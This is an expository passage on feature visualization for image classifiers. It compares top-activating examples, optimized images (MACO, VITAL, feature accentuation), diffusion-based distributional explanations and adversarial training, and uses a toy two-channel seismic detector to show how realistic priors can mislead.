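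To find out how common this was, the researchers examined 25 neurons and 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw, without knowing whether the sentences were the strongest examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random selections. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

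Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The collections occupy different regions of the model's internal space, so the strongest sentences in each come from different places. BERT also puts similar sentences close together, which means that the far end of almost any direction is likely to contain a group of sentences with something in common. Finally, some annotators found patterns much more readily than others. (Choosing only the top examples also introduces a statistical bias.)

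Borowski and colleagues took both the reference photographs and the new ones from ImageNet, so a pattern that holds only within ImageNet would have helped people just as much as a general one. A score of 92% is good evidence that people can predict extreme responses to ImageNet photographs, but they might do much worse with medical scans or drawings.

The researchers propose checking an interpretation on several datasets. Looking beyond the top examples also helps. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided sentences into five groups by activation and found some words whose frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group in all four datasets. A reader could easily miss such a trend in a list of ten sentences.

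None of this shows that optimized inputs would do better. The experiment on BERT didn't test any, and when people predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph, synthetic images had no detectable advantage. But an optimized image doesn't depend on one collection of examples, so it might suggest an interpretation that people would miss by looking only at a dataset.

### Images that are hard to read and images that are wrong

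People may fail to predict a unit's response because they can't make out what an optimized image shows, or because what it shows has little to do with how the unit responds to photographs. An image that people can't make out can still reflect features the network uses. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied look like noise to people, but a new network could use them to classify real photographs.

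Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that distinguished photographs from optimized images and switched a unit's behaviour accordingly. The unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its optimized image could show a recognizable donut. Someone who saw that image would probably expect the unit to respond to photographs of donuts, and would be wrong. When they used such circuits to swap the optimized images of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

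The pattern of errors can help distinguish unreadable images from unfaithful ones. People should hesitate, disagree and score near 50% if an image is unreadable, but confidently agree on a wrong answer if it is clear but unfaithful. Colin and colleagues measured confidence and agreement for this reason, and found that people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though those features had the lowest scores for clicking and agreement.

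The older optimized images show clear signs of being hard to read. Participants in the first experiments were slower and less confident with them, and some described them as exhausting to understand. In the test with covered photographs, people who saw synthetic references were also relatively inconsistent with one another. But unfaithfulness may also contribute, since Inception-V1 processes optimized images and photographs differently in most of its layers.

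A computer could help separate the two causes by predicting a unit's responses from how closely each new photograph resembles the optimized image. If it succeeded where people failed, the image would contain information they couldn't read. Ponce and colleagues reported that this kind of prediction succeeded for a monkey's neuron.

Making images easier to recognize doesn't ensure that they show which features the network uses. Görgün and colleagues scored some of their images by how closely people's descriptions matched the class name. An optimized image that looked exactly like a starfish would score very well, even if the network recognized photographs of starfish only by their orange colour.

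## What changes when the synthetic input is kept close to real data

An optimized input that resembles real data is easier for people to interpret, and the classifier is more likely to process it like an ordinary input. Researchers keep the search near real data in several ways, from discouraging fine detail to generating the image with a second network. All of these methods add information that doesn't come from the classifier, so a more realistic image can be weaker evidence about the classifier.

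### Waves and random shifts

The standard method, from *Feature Visualization*, builds the image out of waves instead of separate pixels and moves it slightly at every step. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give its objective, which is roughly

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[s\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(g \odot z))\big)\Big]$$

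Here $z$ holds the strength and position of each wave, $g$ boosts the coarse waves, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up into an image, and $\tau$ is a random shift, rotation or rescaling. The boost makes each step change coarse structure more than fine detail. This affects which peak the search reaches, but it doesn't rule out any image.

The random transformations favour patterns that keep their score when moved. Suppose a fine pattern scores 20 in one exact position and 1 in each of eight neighbouring positions, while a broad shape scores 6 in all nine. The search selects the broad shape because its average is 6 and the fine pattern's is only 3.1. This probably removes some patterns that are specific to one network, since Crawford and colleagues found that such patterns rarely survive small flips, crops and rotations. It can also remove features the network uses. If every training earthquake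 began five seconds into the window, a detector might rely on that timing, and a search with random shifts would hide it.

Newer networks are harder to visualize this way. Fel and colleagues averaged the spectra of images optimized for a vision transformer and found far more energy at high frequencies than in real photographs. They didn't see this excess in images optimized for older networks such as VGG.

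### Fixing the spectrum

Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, takes the strength of every wave from real photographs and lets the search change only the phase, which determines where the peaks of each wave fall:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[s\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lvert\mathcal{F}(x)\rvert$$

The search varies phase because people recognize objects mainly by it. Fixing $r$ also fixes the image's total energy, so the search needs no separate energy penalty.

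Six other classifiers each recognized between 82% and 97% of the MACO images optimized for a ResNet-50, compared with 20% to 64% of those from the standard method. For images optimized for a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% for MACO and 25% to 62% for the standard method. In a separate test, 174 people judged which of two partly covered photographs activates a unit more. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw standard ones, who did not do significantly better than people who saw no reference images. No group saw photographs as references, so the study doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap between synthetic images and photographs that Borowski and colleagues found.

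The images that activate the network most are less realistic. When Fel and colleagues removed the random cropping, the added noise and the mask that hides unimportant areas, the average logit rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images were further from real examples of their class.

A fixed spectrum would be a serious drawback in seismology. If real earthquakes at a station have most of their energy near 3 Hz, every MACO waveform will too, even one made for a detector that ignores that band. A seismologist could learn something from the timing of the arrivals but nothing from the spectrum, which is one of the main things people want to learn from an optimal waveform. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with images. They write that a picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a misleading feature that a network has learned.

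### Matching activity inside the network

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing the class score. It runs photographs of the class through the network, records the activations in several layers, and adjusts the synthetic image until the values in each channel are distributed much as they were for the photographs.

VITAL compares two distributions by sorting both. Suppose a channel has activations of 3, 9 and 1 at three positions in the synthetic image, and 2, 5 and 4 in a photograph. The largest synthetic value is paired with the largest real one, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, so the targets for 3, 9 and 1 are 4, 5 and 2. The loss is the mean squared difference, which is 6 here, mostly because of the 9. An image that repeats a motif too often produces too many high values, and this loss pushes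 them down.

The table shows results for one ResNet-50. DeepInversion is an earlier method that raises the class score while matching simpler statistics of real activations. CLIP is the separate network that matches images with text.

| Images | Assigned to the intended class by the ResNet-50 | Identified correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
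| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not applicable | 69.1% |

The ResNet-50 fully accepts the images from both DeepInversion and VITAL, but CLIP recognizes more than twice as many of VITAL's images as DeepInversion's. A classifier's own score is therefore a poor measure of how recognizable an image is.

The low figures in the first column are surprising, because the standard method and MACO both maximize the logit of the intended class. The search may have raised other logits even more, as with the hartebeest and the impala. The MACO figure is also hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' finding that *other* networks recognized most of their MACO images. The two groups used different versions of ResNet-50 and different image sizes, so these comparisons seem to depend heavily on the settings.

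VITAL's 99.9% is less surprising, because a network will classify an image as a starfish if the image reproduces the activity that real starfish photographs cause in the last block of layers. But the loss rewards reproducing anything in the reference photographs that affects those layers, whether or not the starfish score depends on it. If every reference photograph of a cow includes grass, the synthetic image will tend to include grass too, even if the cow score doesn't depend on it.

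Görgün and colleagues recognize this problem for units inside the network. For these units, they multiply each activation by its relevance to the target unit, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, which removed some irrelevant background. Their main class images use activations alone. Weighting by relevance is better suited to showing what a network uses, but it can be no more accurate than the relevance scores, which can also give importance to suppressors.

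In one of their examples, they visualized the three units most relevant to the pineapple class, and some of the images showed groups of fruit. They take this as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs show pineapples in groups. Whether the network uses the surrounding fruit to recognize a pineapple remains to be tested. One test would be to compare its pineapple score for photographs of single pineapples with its score for the same photographs after other fruit is added.

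### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* starts the search from a real image $x_0$ and penalizes changes to the activity $f_\ell$ in one layer:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[s(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\big\rVert\Big]$$

The effect of the penalty depends on the layer where it is applied. Penalizing changes to the pixels allows only faint patterns spread over the whole image, much like an adversarial example. Penalizing changes in a late layer allows distortions that don't affect that layer's activations. Applying the penalty in an early layer worked best, because it concentrated the changes on details already in the photograph. The resulting images passed the layer-by-layer test that ordinary optimized images fail.

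This method is the most similar to the tornado study, which also started from real cases and penalized departures from them. An advantage is that it connects each explanation to a particular input, such as a photograph the network misclassified.

Even so, the result can suggest a feature that isn't there. The researchers took a photograph of an iguana and accentuated the classes whose scores it lowered most. Accentuating "school bus" gave the iguana features of a bus, although the network had found nothing like a bus in the original. Conversely, a photograph that already shows a feature as strongly as possible won't change, so a viewer might think the feature is absent. To prevent these mistakes, the researchers add an attribution map, scaled by comparison with many other photographs, that hides the parts of the image where the feature had no effect. The map is needed to establish whether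 a feature mattered in the original photograph, because the altered picture shows only what might raise the score.

### Sampling many images instead of finding one

Another approach is to produce the image with a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers, the code, into a realistic picture. Nguyen and colleagues' survey describes a method that searches for the code $h$ that maximizes $s(G(h)) - R(h)$, where $G$ is the generator and $R$ is a small penalty. The generator made the colours and overall structure much more natural, but the images were not very diverse and resembled the nine validation photographs that activated the unit most.

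Zhou and colleagues argue that an explanation of a feature should describe how the feature changes the distribution of natural images, rather than show a single image. They say the images in an explanation must activate the feature strongly, which they call faithfulness, and stay close to natural images so that people can interpret them. They argue that existing methods usually fail to meet one of these requirements.

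Even with a regularizer, activation maximization can return an input that is unlike typical real data. Maximizing $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the peak of a probability density proportional to $\exp(s(x) - \lambda R(x))$, so every regularizer acts as a crude model of what real images look like. But the peak of a distribution can be very unlike its typical samples. For example, the most likely recording of 1,500 independent zero-mean Gaussian values is all zeros, a flat line, but the chance that a random recording has less than half the typical amplitude is below one in $10^{91}$. A better model of real data would not fix this if the search still returned only the peak.

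Methods that use text prompts to guide an image generator fail to activate a feature strongly when no prompt describes it. For one feature, a method that searches for the best wording reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

Zhou and colleagues' alternative is to look for the distribution $q$ that stays as close as possible to the natural distribution $p$ while having an average score of at least $m$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions:

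$$\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q}[s(x)] \ge m$$

The solution is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\exp(\beta\, s(x))}{Z(\beta)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and a higher target $m$ requires a larger $\beta$. If two photographs are equally common and one scores 2 points more than the other, then at $\beta = 1$ it becomes about 7.4 times as likely. No image is excluded outright, but an image that is almost impossible under $p$ needs an enormous score to become likely.

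### The case against top-scoring examples

Zhou and colleagues object to the sharp cut-off used to select top-scoring photographs, although these are real and so might seem to meet both demands. Most images above a high threshold tend to score just above it. A small change in the threshold also excludes some images completely, which makes the KL divergence between the old and new selections infinite. At the same average score, a selection with a cut-off is at least as far from the natural distribution as $q$ is.

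The last point is true by definition, since $q$ is the closest distribution. The divergence can be infinite even when two selections are nearly the same, as when 1,000 photographs pass one threshold and 990 of them pass a slightly higher one. In the researchers' own simulation with artificial data, the smooth distribution had a smaller advantage when measured by total variation distance, which measures overlap and can't become infinite. Near an average score of 7, a small increase in the target changed the cut-off distribution by 0.035 and the smooth one by 0.019.

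A better argument comes from one of their examples, a set of images generated for a single feature at increasing levels of activation. At low levels the images showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, and at high levels they showed a tennis ball. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would probably call this a tennis-ball feature and miss the court. The BERT experiment also supported looking beyond the extremes. But this is an argument for examining several levels of activation, which researchers can also do with ordinary photographs.

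### Results on DINOv3

To draw samples from $q$, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many small steps. At each step they estimate the finished image and steer it towards a higher feature score. They prove that an ideal version of this procedure samples from $q$. The practical version approximates the ideal one and stops steering once the score passes a set limit.

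They tested it on features from DINOv3, which they found by training a second network to describe the activity in one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They picked 100 of these features at random and tuned each method so that its images activated a feature about as strongly as the top four photographs did. QualiCLIP and NRQM score image quality automatically. The last column is the average of four people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how clearly four images shared a concept.

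| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.0 |
| Text prompts (DiffExplainer) | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.9 |
| The same, with a generator trained only on faces | not reported | 0.48 | 6.74 | not rated |

All four people rated the new method highest, but one put it 0.13 points ahead of MACO and another put it 2.55 points ahead. In a later layer of the network, its QualiCLIP score was almost the same as MACO's. The comparison with MACO also needs caution because the paper's appendix describes MACO as adjusting pixels directly, whereas Fel and colleagues' original method adjusts only the phases of the waves that make up the image.

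In the last row, a generator trained only on faces still beat MACO on both measures of quality, and its NRQM score hardly fell. Few of 100 random features can have much to do with faces, so these scores must mostly reflect how good the generator is at producing images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations depend on the choice of generator.

The clarity ratings show that people could see a common concept in the images, but nobody asked the raters to predict how the feature would respond to new photographs. The raters didn't score the top four photographs either, so the study provides no evidence that its images explain a feature better than natural examples do.

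### A realistic prior hides the second channel

We can apply the formula exactly to the two-channel detector, which uses its second channel only to cancel noise. Let $p$ be the distribution of noise recordings, a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ centred on zero, and let the score be $w \cdot x$. Then

$$p(x)\,e^{\beta\, w\cdot x} \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x-\beta\Sigma w)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\beta\Sigma w)\Big)$$

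The result is the same Gaussian with its centre shifted by $\beta\Sigma w$. The best weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so the shift is $\beta\mu$, or $(\beta, 0)$. At $\beta = 1$, $q$ is exactly the distribution of real earthquake recordings.

This picture would make far more sense to a seismologist than the energy-limited optimum of (0.74, −0.67), because it shows what an earthquake does to the two channels. But it no longer shows that the detector uses the second channel. The data prior has turned the filter into the pattern, as Haufe and colleagues' formula does.

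The picture can also include a feature the detector does not use. Suppose another detector uses only the first channel, with weights (1, 0). Its shift is in the direction $\Sigma w = (1.1, 1)$, so the picture shows almost equal signals in both channels. The second signal appears because real recordings with a high value in the first channel usually have a high value in the second as well.

| Weights of the detector | Channels it uses | Optimum with limited energy | Direction of the shift with a data prior |
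|---|---|---|---|
| (5.24, −4.76) | Both | (0.74, −0.67) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | First only | (1, 0) | (1.1, 1) |

For both detectors, a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about the second channel from the realistic picture and the right one from the unrealistic picture. Someone who knew $\Sigma$ could still recover the direction of the weights by multiplying the shift by $\Sigma^{-1}$, but nobody can do this calculation for photographs by looking at them.

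A small difference in realism can determine which of the two pictures is chosen. Moving the average noise recording to either (1, 0) or (0.55, −0.50), the latter in the direction of the weights, raises the first detector's average score by 5.24. The KL divergence from the noise distribution is 2.62 for the first shift and 2.73 for the second, a difference of 4%. Using an energy penalty amounts to assuming that the channels vary independently and equally, and under that assumption the formula gives the direction of the weights.

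The same problem arises with non-Gaussian data. If $s$ is a classifier's log probability for class $c$, $\beta$ is 1 and $p$ covers all real inputs, then $q$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$. Nguyen and colleagues describe activation maximization with a prior this way. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, then by Bayes' rule $q$ is the distribution of real examples of the class, so two such classifiers could produce identical pictures even if they rely on different measurements.

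Photographs contain many correlations like the one between the two channels. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear detectors to recognize 148 kinds of object, such as horses, from the activity inside a ResNet-50. For each object, they trained a second detector using only the first detector's false positives as positive examples, so none of those examples contained the object. The second detectors were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing. A realistic image generated for the second horse detector could easily contain a horse, because horses often appear in the surroundings that detector responds to.

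Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". They suggest that the prior should sometimes describe something other than the raw data. When researchers infer rock structure from seismic recordings, for example, the prior could describe how fast waves travel through the rock instead of the waveforms.

### Did the face come from the generator?

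Bladon and Bent raise a related objection to brain studies that use generators. If an image optimized for the face area shows a face, that may be because the generator tends to produce faces rather than because the model of the brain associates that area with faces.

The simplest control is to run the generator without guidance. Since $q(x)/p(x) = \exp(\beta s(x))/Z(\beta)$, the network's influence is the difference between guided and unguided images. If guidance raised the share of images containing a face from 60% to 66%, that would mean the network had contributed little, but the generator alone couldn't explain a rise from 2% to 66%. Zhou and colleagues made this kind of comparison for one feature, whose mean activation was about 0.001 in 2,000 unguided images and reached 16.2 with guidance.

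That result shows that the guidance caused the high activation, but much of the images' content may still come from elsewhere. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues held a feature's activation between 16 and 18 while guiding the generator more and more strongly towards a text description of a great white shark. The images changed greatly, although the activation barely did. They use this to argue against adding a second goal to the search. It also means that very different images can activate a feature equally, and the prior then strongly influences which of them we see.

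A second control is to use a generator trained on photographs without people or animals. If it still produced eyes and noses when guided by the face area, those features would have to come from the network rather than the generator. Bladon and Bent's own search comes close to this control, since it used no generator and still found facial features. A third control is to keep the generator but guide it with a different brain region, or with the same network after randomizing its weights. If faces appear under every kind of guidance, they are not evidence about the face area.

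None of these controls shows which part of the face matters. Even if a network responds only to eyes, guidance will make whole faces more common, because eyes in photographs nearly always come with noses and mouths. Concluding that the network uses noses and mouths would be the same error as concluding that the unused second channel mattered because a signal appeared there. To test each part separately, researchers would have to remove the eyes or the mouth from real photographs and measure how the network's output changes.

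### Training a different network

Researchers can also get more recognizable images by changing the network instead of the search. In adversarial training, each step first finds the small change to every input that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights to classify the changed inputs correctly:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

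Fel and colleagues note that high-frequency patterns are less common in images optimized for networks trained this way. According to *Feature Accentuation*, earlier methods could make convincing edits to photographs only with such a network or a generator. Zimmermann and colleagues found that images optimized for such a network are also more useful to people.

These clearer images are not a better view of what image classifiers in general have learned, and the two-channel detector shows why. If an adversary can change each recording by a total length of up to 0.4, the ordinary detector's accuracy is 46%. The linear detector that is most accurate under this attack has weights in the direction (0.97, −0.24). It raises accuracy under attack to 54% but lowers accuracy on unaltered recordings from 87% to 73%.

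The robust detector's energy-limited optimum is also (0.97, −0.24), which is much closer to the real signal of (1, 0) than the ordinary detector's optimum is. Only 6% of its energy is in the second channel, compared with 45% for the ordinary detector. This picture is accurate, with nothing hidden by a prior. The robust detector relies much less on cancelling noise, because an adversary can exploit the large opposing weights that cancellation requires. Setting the second channel to zero lowers the robust detector's accuracy by 5 percentage points and the ordinary detector's by 19.

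Something similar probably happens with photographs. Adversarial training discourages a network from using the faint, easily reversed patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Images optimized for the adversarially trained network should contain fewer of these patterns, while the ordinary network still uses them.
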